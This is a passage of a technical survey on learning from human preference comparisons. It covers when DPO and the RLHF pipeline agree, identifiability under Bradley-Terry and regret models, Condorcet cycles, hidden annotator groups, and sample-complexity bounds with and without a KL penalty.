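An unlinked response also lies behind the earlier example in which DPO and the pipeline disagree, with a reference policy of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and a single choice of the first response over the second. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, write $a$ and $b$ for the trained policy's probabilities of these two responses. The DPO loss is then

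$$\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

The third response doesn't appear in the formula, so it can have any share below 1. For example, (0.1, 0, 0.9) fits as well as the pipeline's (1, 0, 0).

More judgements of the same pair don't solve the problem. Suppose 100 people compare the two responses and 73 prefer the first. With $\beta=1$, the pipeline gives the three responses probabilities of (0.73, 0.27, 0). DPO requires only that the first response be 2.70 times as likely as the second, so it also allows (0.073, 0.027, 0.9).

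The difference arises because DPO drops the constraint that the policy must give zero probability wherever the reference policy does. The derivation of DPO starts from optimal policies, which always meet this constraint when rewards are finite, but then allows the network to represent any policy. For the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), the implied reward of the third response would be $\beta\log(0.9/0)$, which is infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that every policy the pipeline can reach also minimises the DPO loss, and use this example to show that some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by the pipeline.

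They also tested small neural networks on a made-up task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the data covered only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, so the problem can appear in practice without exact zeros. The pipeline's reward model also scored some responses outside the data too high, but PPO kept their probabilities low because it applies the KL penalty to responses the policy itself generates.

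### Tasks with many steps

So far each response has had a single reward. In a game or an AI agent's long task, each step can have its own reward, and people compare sequences of steps. A sequence's total reward is its *return*, in which later rewards may count for less. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which rewards are compatible with unlimited comparisons when people's choices follow a logistic model based on returns.

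How much comparisons reveal about the reward depends on what people compare. If they can compare fragments of any length, including a single step against no steps, the data determines the reward of every possible step. If they compare only complete sequences, reward functions that divide the same total differently among the steps fit the data equally well. In a two-step task, for example, rewards of 0 and 2 add up to the same total as rewards of 1.5 and 0.5.

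The general form of this change is called *potential shaping*. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state $s$ of the task and replaces the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. When we add up the steps, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ at the starting state. If $\Phi$ is the same at every starting state, all returns shift by the same amount and no choice probability changes. When people compare only responses to the same prompt, $\Phi$ can also differ between prompts, and this gives the prompt-only constant again.

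Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, even with an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. Not knowing which step earned the reward is therefore harmless if the policy is used in the same environment. Comparisons also don't constrain the rewards of events that can't happen in that environment, and a new environment may make those events possible.

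Noise-free comparisons are more of a problem here because they give only the order of the outcomes. When outcomes are random, the best action may involve a gamble, and the order alone can't show whether it is worth taking.

### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

All these results assume that people compare sequences by their total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox et al., 2022) proposes that people instead respond to regret, which is how much worse each decision was than the best one available. Regret here is measured within a sequence and without a KL penalty. Suppose a robot is walking to a goal and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a return of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But each step away from the goal wastes one step and requires another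 to undo it, so the second clip has a total regret of 4. With a logistic link, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives an example with the same return and regret. Knox et al. (2022) found that regret predicted human choices better than total reward did and led to better learned rewards.

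The regret model ties the reward and policy together more closely. Evaluating the likelihood of a candidate reward requires calculating regret, which means first finding the best policy for that reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes contrastive preference learning, which fits the policy directly and so avoids recalculating the best policy's value each time the reward changes.

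If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by reward, the fitted "reward" will be the negative of regret, known as the *optimal advantage*. On average over random outcomes, this equals the true reward after potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to the value of each state under the best policy. In the same environment, both therefore have the same optimal policies. In a new environment, the states may have different values, and the mistake can change the policy.

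The two models agree when both sequences start in the same state, run to the end and involve no randomness in the environment. Complete responses to a single prompt meet all three conditions, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. The difference between the models therefore doesn't affect ordinary language-model comparisons, but it could matter for conversations in which the user's replies are unpredictable.

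### When people's preferences form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that everyone shares the same rewards. Suppose instead that three people each rank the responses consistently but differently. From best to worst, the first person's ranking is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two of the three people then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) discusses this pattern, known as a *Condorcet cycle*.

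No reward can reproduce these frequencies. Odds of two to one require a reward gap of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, so A's reward must exceed B's by that amount, B's must exceed C's, and C's must exceed A's. The gaps around any loop must add up to zero, but these add up to 2.08.

If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives the responses equal rewards, and the trained policy is the same as the reference policy. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the model fits perfectly and the cycle doesn't appear in the data. The model then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C. With the reference policy of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $\beta=1$, the trained policy is (0.71, 0.21, 0.07), so the probability of C falls from 0.2 to 0.07.

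Halpern and colleagues show that, when the reward function is unconstrained and data is unlimited, fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO's policy ranks responses the same way. This ranking therefore favours responses that do reasonably well against many alternatives, and it can depend on which alternatives the dataset includes.

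According to Pukdee and colleagues, whether a Bradley-Terry model fits preference data depends on how the responses are produced. Some Bradley-Terry reward always fits if the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate sources for each prompt, but there may be none that fits if someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one. In a simulation where the model was wrong, the estimated rewards still converged to the closest Bradley-Terry fit. But after 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the model was correct.

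### Hidden groups of annotators

Differences between people can also go unnoticed when a reward does fit the comparisons. Suppose everyone in one population has a reward gap of 0.48 in favour of the first of two responses, while in another population 70% have a gap of 2 in its favour and 30% have a gap of 6 against it. About 62% choose the first response in both populations, yet the average gap is 0.48 in one and −0.4 in the other. A developer who wants to maximise average reward should favour different responses for the two populations, but can't tell from the comparisons which population produced them. Averaging also assumes that rewards are on the same scale for everyone, so people who choose more consistently have more influence.

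*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a starker example. Suppose rewards are linear in known features, and half the population has weights $\eta$ while the other half has $-\eta$. Each response in a pair is then preferred half the time, as it would be if nobody had any preference.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses distinguishes an indifferent population from a divided one, even when every pair splits 50:50 in both. Suppose the responses have a single feature, with values −1, 0 and 1. If everyone is indifferent, each response gets a third of the choices. If half the population gives the feature a weight of 2 and the other half gives it −2, the middle response gets only 12% of the choices and the others get 44% each.

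Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics that makes this general. Rewards are linear, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\psi(x,y)$, where $\psi$ lists the features and each person's weights come from an unknown density $f$. People choose according to the multi-response version of Bradley-Terry. One choice per person, from unlimited people, then identifies $f$ under four conditions:

- The moments $m_l=\int\|\eta\|^l f(\eta)\,d\eta$ are finite for all $l\ge1$ and satisfy the Carleman condition, $\sum_{l\ge1}m_l^{-1/l}=\infty$. This rules out distributions with very heavy tails.
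- The feature vector of each response varies over an open set that contains zero, so the data includes variation in every direction.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- Each person chooses from at least three responses.

The second condition is hard to meet for text, because a dataset contains a limited number of responses and their features may not vary freely. But the result doesn't depend on the logistic model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study rewards that follow a multivariate normal distribution across people, with correlations between responses. For three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations produce the same pairwise frequencies. If people instead choose the best of three responses, their choices identify the means and correlations, once the overall level and scale are fixed.

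Another solution is to keep track of who made each choice. Chidambaram and colleagues show that we can solve for one person's weights from many varied comparisons, but we need at least as many comparisons as features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, so collecting enough comparisons from each annotator would be impractical. Learning the distribution of weights across the population takes far fewer comparisons per person, and Halpern and colleagues report that two can be enough under mild conditions. For example, suppose each person in the divided population above makes two comparisons between responses whose features differ by 1. Each person's two choices point in the same direction 79% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone is indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues describe pairwise comparisons as insufficient for any finite number of answers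 per person, but their proof covers only one answer each.

Some developers may already have the information they need. Each ranking that Ouyang and colleagues collected contains several choices by one person, but the standard training loss treats those choices as separate and does not use the person's identity.

In practice, letting users choose among three options instead of two has so far brought modest gains. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and had each user make one choice. Their algorithm alternates between estimating each user's personality and training a separate policy for each personality. With three options instead of two, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but fell from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Policies trained with knowledge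 of each user's true personality reached 71 to 77%.

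## How many comparisons does a good policy need?

If regret includes the KL penalty, it can fall in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, so ten times the data gives about a tenth of the regret. Without the penalty, the general guarantee is the slower $1/\sqrt n$, and the same improvement takes a hundred times the data. Both rates depend on *coverage*, which is how well the responses in the data represent those that the policy would produce. If coverage is poor, more data of the same kind may not help.

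### How fast the reward estimate improves

Zhu and colleagues analyse linear rewards, $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with $d$ features. Let $\eta^*$ be the true weights, $\hat\eta$ the maximum-likelihood estimate, and $\Delta\phi_i$ the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\eta-\eta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\;\le\;C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2},\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Delta\phi_i\Delta\phi_i^\top.$$

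The remaining symbols are:

- $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top M v}$, a measure of length in which the matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts.
- $\gamma=1/(2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}})$, the slope of the logistic function at $r_{\max}$, the largest reward that the model allows.
- $B$, the greatest length allowed for the vector of weights.
- $\lambda$, a small number added to $\Sigma$ in case some features never vary between compared responses. It can be zero if the comparisons vary in every direction that the weights can.
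- $C$, a numerical constant.

When $\lambda$ is zero, the square of the left-hand side is the mean squared error of the estimated reward gaps on the pairs in the dataset. The typical error in a gap therefore scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$, so doubling the number of reward features requires about twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy.

The factor $\gamma$ can matter more than the number of features. It is about 0.20 when the largest reward is 1 and 0.0066 when it is 5. Because the bound contains $\gamma^2n$, the second case needs roughly 870 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. When the gap between two rewards is large, people choose almost unanimously, so their choices provide little information about its exact size. This is a worst case; a dataset of mostly close calls would be much more informative.

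The same analysis covers rankings of several responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, gives a bound of the same form, but $n$ is the number of rankings, so a ranking of nine responses adds only one to $n$ even though it yields 36 pairs. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings is more precise in large samples, so the common practice of splitting them wastes some information.

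### When a good reward estimate gives a bad policy

The bound controls errors only on the kinds of pairs that people compared. A weight that the comparisons can't determine could be badly wrong without affecting the left-hand side. Optimizing a policy for the highest estimated reward will tend to exploit such errors.

Consider three responses with separate rewards, where B has a true reward of 1 and A and C have 0. People compare A with B thousands of times, but only one person compares B with C. With probability 0.27, that person chooses C. The likelihood then keeps rising with C's reward, so the estimate goes as high as the model allows, and a greedy policy (one that always gives the response with the highest estimated reward) gives C every time. Its regret without the penalty is 1 in that case, so its expected regret is at least 0.27. More comparisons of A with B don't lower this bound.

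Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can occur with linear rewards too. They construct a problem with four responses in which the greedy policy without the penalty has expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n$ above 1. In the same problem, a pessimistic estimator, which lowers its estimates of rewards that the data leaves uncertain, achieves regret of order $1/\sqrt n$.

Their general guarantee for the pessimistic estimator contains an explicit measure of coverage. If $\Sigma$ is invertible and the limit on rewards is fixed, the regret without the penalty is at most of order

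$$\Lambda\sqrt{\frac dn},\qquad \Lambda=\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))-v\big]\Big\|_2,$$

where $\pi^*(x)$ is here the response with the highest true reward. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ gives more weight to feature directions that varied little across the compared pairs. $\Lambda$ is therefore small when the data varies in the directions that distinguish the best responses, even if other directions are poorly covered. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

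The fixed vector $v$ is needed because comparisons reveal only differences between responses. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature is the same for both, so comparing them reveals nothing about its weight, and without $v$ coverage would look infinitely bad. But a shared feature can't affect the choice between the responses, so its weight doesn't matter here. Setting $v$ to (1, 0) removes the feature and gives $\Lambda=1$.

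Zhu and colleagues see these results as a theoretical reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near responses that the data covers.

### Bounds for the pipeline and the direct method

Nika and colleagues derive separate bounds for the two-stage pipeline and DPO. The reward is linear in $d_R$ features, and the policy is log-linear in $d_P$ features. Both models can represent the truth, and both methods solve their optimisation problems exactly. Leaving out constants, logarithms and coverage factors, regret without the penalty is at most

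$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}+D}_{\text{two-stage pipeline}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{\frac{d_P}{\beta n}+D}_{\text{direct method}}.$$

Here $D$ is the difference between regret without the penalty and regret with it. This difference is at most $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the best unpenalised policy from the reference policy. The coverage factors depend on the feature direction in which the compared responses vary least, which is a stricter standard than Zhu and colleagues' $\Lambda$.

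The pipeline's bound depends on the number of reward features, and the direct method's on the number of policy features. The temperature $\beta$ also matters more for the direct method, because lowering it reduces $D$ in both bounds but increases the direct method's other term. The best compromise for the direct method is a temperature of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, which makes its regret the same order. Its regret then depends on sample size in the same way as the pipeline's.

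If both models have $d$ features and the temperature $\beta$ is fixed, the direct method's first term is smaller than the pipeline's once the number of comparisons $n$ exceeds $d/\beta^2$. With 4,096 features and a temperature of 0.1, that threshold is about 410,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. Nika and colleagues conclude that the pipeline has the advantage with small samples and the direct method with large ones.

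That conclusion can't hold when the reward and policy models use the same features. The two methods then return the same policy, by the earlier equivalence, apart from any effect of the proofs' limits on the size of the weights. The difference in rates comes from the proofs. The pipeline's bound builds on Zhu and colleagues' results, which were designed for regret without a penalty. The direct method's bound uses the curvature that the KL penalty gives the objective, and the same argument would apply to the pipeline.

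The policy can have more features than the reward, though, and then the direct method has to estimate more quantities from the same comparisons. Nika and colleagues expect this to matter most in tasks with many steps, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

### Why the penalty makes regret fall faster

With the penalty counted, regret is the KL divergence of the learned policy from the best policy, multiplied by $\beta$. Let $\Delta(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-r(x,y)$ be the error in the estimated reward. The learned policy is then the best policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ and rescaled. Expanding the KL divergence for small errors gives

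$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\Delta(x,y)\big].$$

Regret grows roughly with the square of the reward error $\Delta$, because a small change to the best policy has almost no effect on the objective. Halving the reward error therefore cuts the regret to about a quarter. Since reward errors shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, regret shrinks as $1/n$. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't affect the variance, and this is the part of the reward that comparisons can't identify.

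In the earlier three-response example, the estimated rewards are 0, 0.99 and 2.38, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The variance of the error under the best policy is 0.037, so the approximation gives a regret of 0.018, close to the 0.02 calculated directly.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a version that doesn't require small errors. They show that regret on the penalised objective is at most $1/\beta$ times the squared reward error, averaged over responses from a policy that is optimal for some reward between the true one and the estimate. Earlier analyses bounded the regret by the size of the error instead of its square, which gave the $1/\sqrt n$ rate even for the penalised objective.

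A greedy policy has no such smoothness, because a tiny error can flip its choice between two nearly equal responses. With $n$ comparisons of two such responses, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $2/\sqrt n$. If the true gap is also $2/\sqrt n$, the greedy policy chooses the worse response about 16% of the time, so its expected regret is $0.32/\sqrt n$. Mistakes are much rarer when the gap is large. With a gap of 1 and 100 comparisons, the worse response wins a majority less than once in 10,000 times. The $1/\sqrt n$ guarantee covers gaps of any size, but greedy regret can fall much faster when the gaps are large and the coverage is good.

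### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 1/2, and $\beta=1$. If the true reward gap is $g$, people choose the first response with probability $p=\sigma(g)$, and the best policy gives it with the same probability. The policy fitted to $n$ comparisons gives it with probability $\hat p$, the share of those comparisons in which people chose it.

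We can write the expected regret as half the curvature of the objective multiplied by the variance of the estimated gap:

$$\mathbb E\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\big]\;\approx\;\frac12\cdot\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{curvature}}\cdot\underbrace{\frac{1}{n\,p(1-p)}}_{\text{variance of }\hat g}\;=\;\frac{1}{2n}.$$

The curvature measures how much regret an error in the estimated gap causes. The variance of the estimate is the inverse of the information in the data, and each comparison contributes information of $p(1-p)$. The curvature contains the same factor, so the two cancel, and expected regret is about 0.005 for 100 comparisons, whatever the true gap. When one response is much better, the gap is harder to estimate, but an error in it causes proportionally less regret.

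Individual samples vary around this average. If the true gap is 1 and 80 of 100 people choose the better response, seven more than expected, the regret is 0.013.

The cancellation depends on $\beta=1$. With a uniform reference policy and another temperature, the best policy gives the first response with probability $q=\sigma(g/\beta)$, and in large samples the expected regret is

$$\frac{1}{2n}\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{\beta\,p(1-p)}.$$

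At $\beta=0.1$, the regret is $5/n$ when the responses are equally good, so reaching a regret of 0.005 takes 1,000 comparisons instead of 100. If the gap is 1, the regret is close to zero, because the policy already gives the better response almost every time and a moderate error in the estimated gap barely changes that. A weaker penalty therefore increases regret when the responses are close in quality and reduces it when one is clearly better.

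### Choosing comparisons for the policy

With many features, curvature and information become matrices. Let

$$G=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[\phi(x,y)\big],\qquad I=\mathbb E\big[p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top\big],$$

where the second average is over the compared pairs and $p$ is each pair's choice probability. An error $h$ in the reward weights costs the policy about $\tfrac12h^\top Gh$, and the covariance of the maximum-likelihood estimate is about $I^{-1}/n$. The expected regret with the penalty is therefore approximately

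$$\frac{1}{2n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(GI^{-1}\big).$$

If the two matrices were equal, this would be $d/(2n)$, or about 0.02 for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons. In practice, some feature directions may matter for the policy but vary little in the data, and these can dominate the trace.

This formula also shows which comparisons to collect. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing pairs whose feature difference is poorly covered so far, which improves the reward estimate everywhere. But some errors in the reward affect the policy more than others. In the three-response example with $\beta=0.5$, the best policy gives A only 4% of the time, so errors in the A–B gap matter less. Dividing 200 comparisons equally between the pairs A–B and B–C minimizes the total variance of the two estimated gaps and gives an expected regret of about 0.0099. Moving 36 comparisons from A–B to B–C raises that variance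 by 15% but lowers the regret to about 0.0088.

*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this trace to choose comparisons when language models supply many of the labels. The paper models a judge's choices by adding a bias to the human reward gap. If a judge favours long answers, for example, its choices between a long and a short answer reflect both human preferences and this bias. Some of the apparent information about the human reward then goes into estimating the bias, so the matrix $I$ has to exclude that information.

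A proof shows that, in large samples, no estimator can do better than the corrected trace formula when the true weights could lie anywhere in a small neighbourhood. An estimator can be constructed that matches the formula, provided the data includes enough human labels. A selection rule that weights errors by their effect on the policy but ignores the judge's bias can choose worse comparisons. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, correcting for the bias reduced an estimate of policy regret by 29.1% on average across 17 judges.

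### Covering every policy or only the best one

The trace formula describes large samples with a fixed set of features. Guarantees for more general reward models have to specify how errors on the observed responses relate to errors elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues (2024) define a coverage coefficient $D_{\rm cov}^2$ as the largest possible value of

$$\frac{\big[r(x,y)-r'(x,y)-b(x)\big]^2}{\mathbb E_{x'}\mathrm{Var}_{y'\sim\pi_{\rm ref}}\big[r(x',y')-r'(x',y')\big]}$$

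over all pairs of candidate rewards $r$ and $r'$ and all prompts and responses. The prompt-only term $b(x)$ removes differences that comparisons can't detect. A small coefficient means that two rewards which nearly agree on the reference policy's typical responses must nearly agree on every response. For a linear reward, the coefficient can be of order $d$ if the reference policy varies its responses well.

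Their method collects comparisons in two batches. The responses in the first batch come from the reference policy, and those in the second come from a policy trained on the first batch. To reach a regret of $\varepsilon$ with the penalty, the batches need to be of order

$$\frac{D_{\rm cov}^2}{\beta^2}\,e^{r_{\max}}\log N\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}\,e^{r_{\max}}\log N,$$

where $N$ counts the distinguishable rewards in the reward class. For a linear reward, $\log N$ is roughly the number of features. Coverage affects only the first batch, whose size hardly depends on the target $\varepsilon$, while the second grows as $1/\varepsilon$, which corresponds to regret falling as $1/n$. The factor $e^{r_{\max}}$ appears because the data are comparisons, and it reflects the same difficulty with nearly unanimous choices as Zhu and colleagues' $\gamma$. A parallel theorem, for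 people who give each response a numerical score, replaces it with $r_{\max}^2$.

This result doesn't apply to a fixed dataset, because the second batch depends on a trained policy. With fixed data, the coverage coefficient multiplies the entire number of comparisons needed. The coverage condition is also demanding, because the data must be informative about every response, including bad ones that no sensible policy would give.

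A weaker condition covers only the best policy. One measure is the largest ratio between that policy's probabilities and the reference policy's:

$$C^*=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

In the three-response example with $\beta=1$, C has the largest ratio, 0.53/0.2, so $C^*$ is about 2.6. Covering every possible policy would require a ratio of 5, because a policy that always gives C has a ratio of 1/0.2. The difference is much larger for a language model, since some possible responses have almost no probability under the reference policy. The earlier limit of $e^{1/\beta}$ for rewards between 0 and 1 also applies to $C^*$, but it is already about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

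Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that covering the best policy is enough for the $1/n$ rate on fixed data if the reward estimate is pessimistic. They also prove that some dependence on $C^*$ is unavoidable. Their main theorems assume noisy numerical rewards, and they extend the analysis to comparisons. They find that replacing the KL penalty with a stronger one, such as the chi-squared divergence, removes the need for any coverage condition. They then measure regret with that penalty, which keeps both the learned policy and the best policy close to the reference.

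Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, refine the result for the case where every response has its own reward. With $S$ prompts and $A$ responses to each, the pessimistic method's regret with the penalty is of order

$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\quad\text{if }\beta\ge\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}},\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\quad\text{otherwise},$$

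and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. The data again consist of noisy rewards. The faster rate therefore begins when $n$ reaches about $SAC^*/\beta^2$. For one prompt with three responses and $C^*=2$, that is around 600 observations at $\beta=0.1$ and 60,000 at $\beta=0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This threshold has the same form as the $d/\beta^2$ at which Nika and colleagues' bounds cross. With less data than this, the penalty is too weak for its curvature to help.

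Pessimism isn't always necessary. Ji and colleagues note that Wu and colleagues, analyzing greedy sampling, obtain the $1/n$ rate from comparisons without pessimism, but with an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor grows quickly as $\beta$ falls, so the guarantee is useful mainly when the penalty is strong.

### The number of prompts

All these analyses assume that once the reward is known, finding the best policy for it requires no more data. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the opposite case, where the true rewards are available during training but the developer trains on only $n$ prompts and wants the policy to work on new ones. For linear rewards and a matching policy class, they prove that regret, with the penalty included, is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, if the features seen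 in training cover more of the feature space as prompts are added. After $T$ steps of gradient ascent, the bound has an additional term of order $T^{-1/4}$.

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, so the result doesn't conflict with the $1/n$ rate for comparisons. The result concerns a separate source of error in the pipeline's second stage. Prompts without human labels are cheap compared with human judgements, so this error is easier to reduce.

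### Learning theory for DPO without a true reward

The results so far assume that some reward explains people's choices. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, drop that assumption and treat DPO as a prediction problem. Their measure is the *excess logistic loss*, which is the expected DPO loss minus the lowest loss that any predictor of people's choices could achieve. For a neural network with bounded outputs, they prove that the excess loss is at most the sum of three terms:

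- The network's approximation error, which shrinks as the network grows.
- The departure of people's preferences from the Bradley-Terry model, which neither a larger network nor more data can reduce.
- The estimation error, which includes a term of order $1/\sqrt n$ and another that depends on the complexity of the network.

To measure the departure from Bradley-Terry, they add the log-odds of choice around every loop of three responses. The total is zero for every loop exactly when a Bradley-Terry reward fits. The second term in the bound is 1/24 of the average squared total for three responses drawn at random. In the Condorcet cycle described earlier, the total is 2.08, and the term is 0.040 if the three responses are equally likely and drawn independently. The best Bradley-Terry fit then has an excess loss of 0.038, so the bound is nearly exact in this case.

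Wills and colleagues also convert the loss into accuracy, which is how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy. Accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2\times\text{excess loss}}$, so an excess loss of 0.01 guarantees accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the best. Neither measure accounts for how much probability the policy gives to responses outside the data, so neither is regret. The theorem also doesn't give an overall rate in $n$, because it doesn't specify how large the network should be for a given dataset.

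### How much can more comparisons gain?

A developer may care less about the distance to the best policy than about the improvement over the starting model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on that improvement. In their model, rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability $\rho$. The pairs for comparison are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the starting policy, the expected gain in reward satisfies

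$$\text{gain}\;\le\;s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2\rho M)\}}.$$

The part involving $M$ comes from the limited number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2\rho M$ suit the prompt. The data gives no information about responses outside the comparisons, so the policy can do no better than give the best of those $2\rho M$. The highest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

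If one response in a thousand suits the prompt, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 2.5 standard deviations, and a million raise the limit to 3.9. The formula can also help decide how far to let the policy move, since a KL divergence much above $\log(1+2\rho M)$ can't increase the limit. That value is about 3 for 10,000 comparisons and about 7.6 for a million.

Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and policy that achieve a gain of nearly this order, even with noisy choices. The dataset includes comparisons of every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, so the gain grows as $\sqrt{\log(\rho\sqrt{2M})}$ once the KL limit is large enough.

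They then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain achieved, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The experiments therefore show strongly diminishing returns but don't firmly establish the square root.

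These diminishing returns are compatible with regret that falls as $1/n$. When rewards depend on a fixed set of features, each comparison improves the estimate for every response, and the policy approaches a fixed best policy. When rewards are independent across responses, a comparison improves the estimate only for the two responses in it, and progress comes from finding better responses by chance. Real reward models fall between these cases because they generalise imperfectly to unseen responses.

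### Rates and assumptions compared

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and limits on the size of rewards. "Best policy covered" means that the data represents the responses of the best policy, though not necessarily those of other policies.

| Setting | Data | Main assumption | Rate | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy, Zhu and colleagues | Fixed comparisons | Linear reward, best policy covered | Can stay above 0.1 | Regret without penalty |
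| Pessimistic policy, Zhu and colleagues | Fixed comparisons | Linear reward, best policy covered | $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ | Regret without penalty |
| Two-stage pipeline, Nika and colleagues | Fixed comparisons | Linear reward, all feature directions covered | $\sqrt{d_R/n}+D$ | Regret without penalty |
| Direct method, Nika and colleagues | Fixed comparisons | Log-linear policy, all feature directions covered | $d_P/(\beta n)+D$ | Regret without penalty |
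| Chosen comparisons, Du and colleagues | Human and model judgements | Linear reward, known form of judge bias, large $n$ | $\mathrm{tr}(GI^{-1})/(2n)$ | Regret with penalty |
| Two batches, Zhao and colleagues (2024) | Comparisons, second batch from a trained policy | All responses covered | $\log N/(\beta n)$ after the first batch | Regret with penalty |
| Pessimistic policy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) | Fixed, noisy rewards; extended to comparisons | Best policy covered | $1/n$, multiplied by coverage | Regret with penalty |
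| Separate reward per response, Ji and colleagues | Fixed, noisy rewards | Best policy covered | $SAC^*/(\beta n)$ or $\sqrt{SAC^*/n}$ | Regret with penalty |
| Limited prompts, Li and colleagues (2026) | $n$ prompts with true rewards | Linear reward, growing feature coverage | $1/\sqrt n$ | Regret with penalty |
| DPO with a neural network, Wills and colleagues | Fixed comparisons | Smooth underlying score, no true reward needed | $1/\sqrt n$ plus network and model errors | Excess logistic loss |
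| Limit on improvement, Aouad and colleagues | $M$ comparisons | Independent normal rewards | At most $s\sqrt{2\log(1+2\rho M)}$ | Gain over starting policy |

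## How can doubt about the reward shape the policy in a single objective?

A reward model trained on a finite number of comparisons overrates some responses and underrates others. Training a policy against it moves probability towards responses with high estimated rewards, which are especially likely to be overrated. The policy's true reward therefore tends to be lower than its estimated reward, even if the reward model is right on average.

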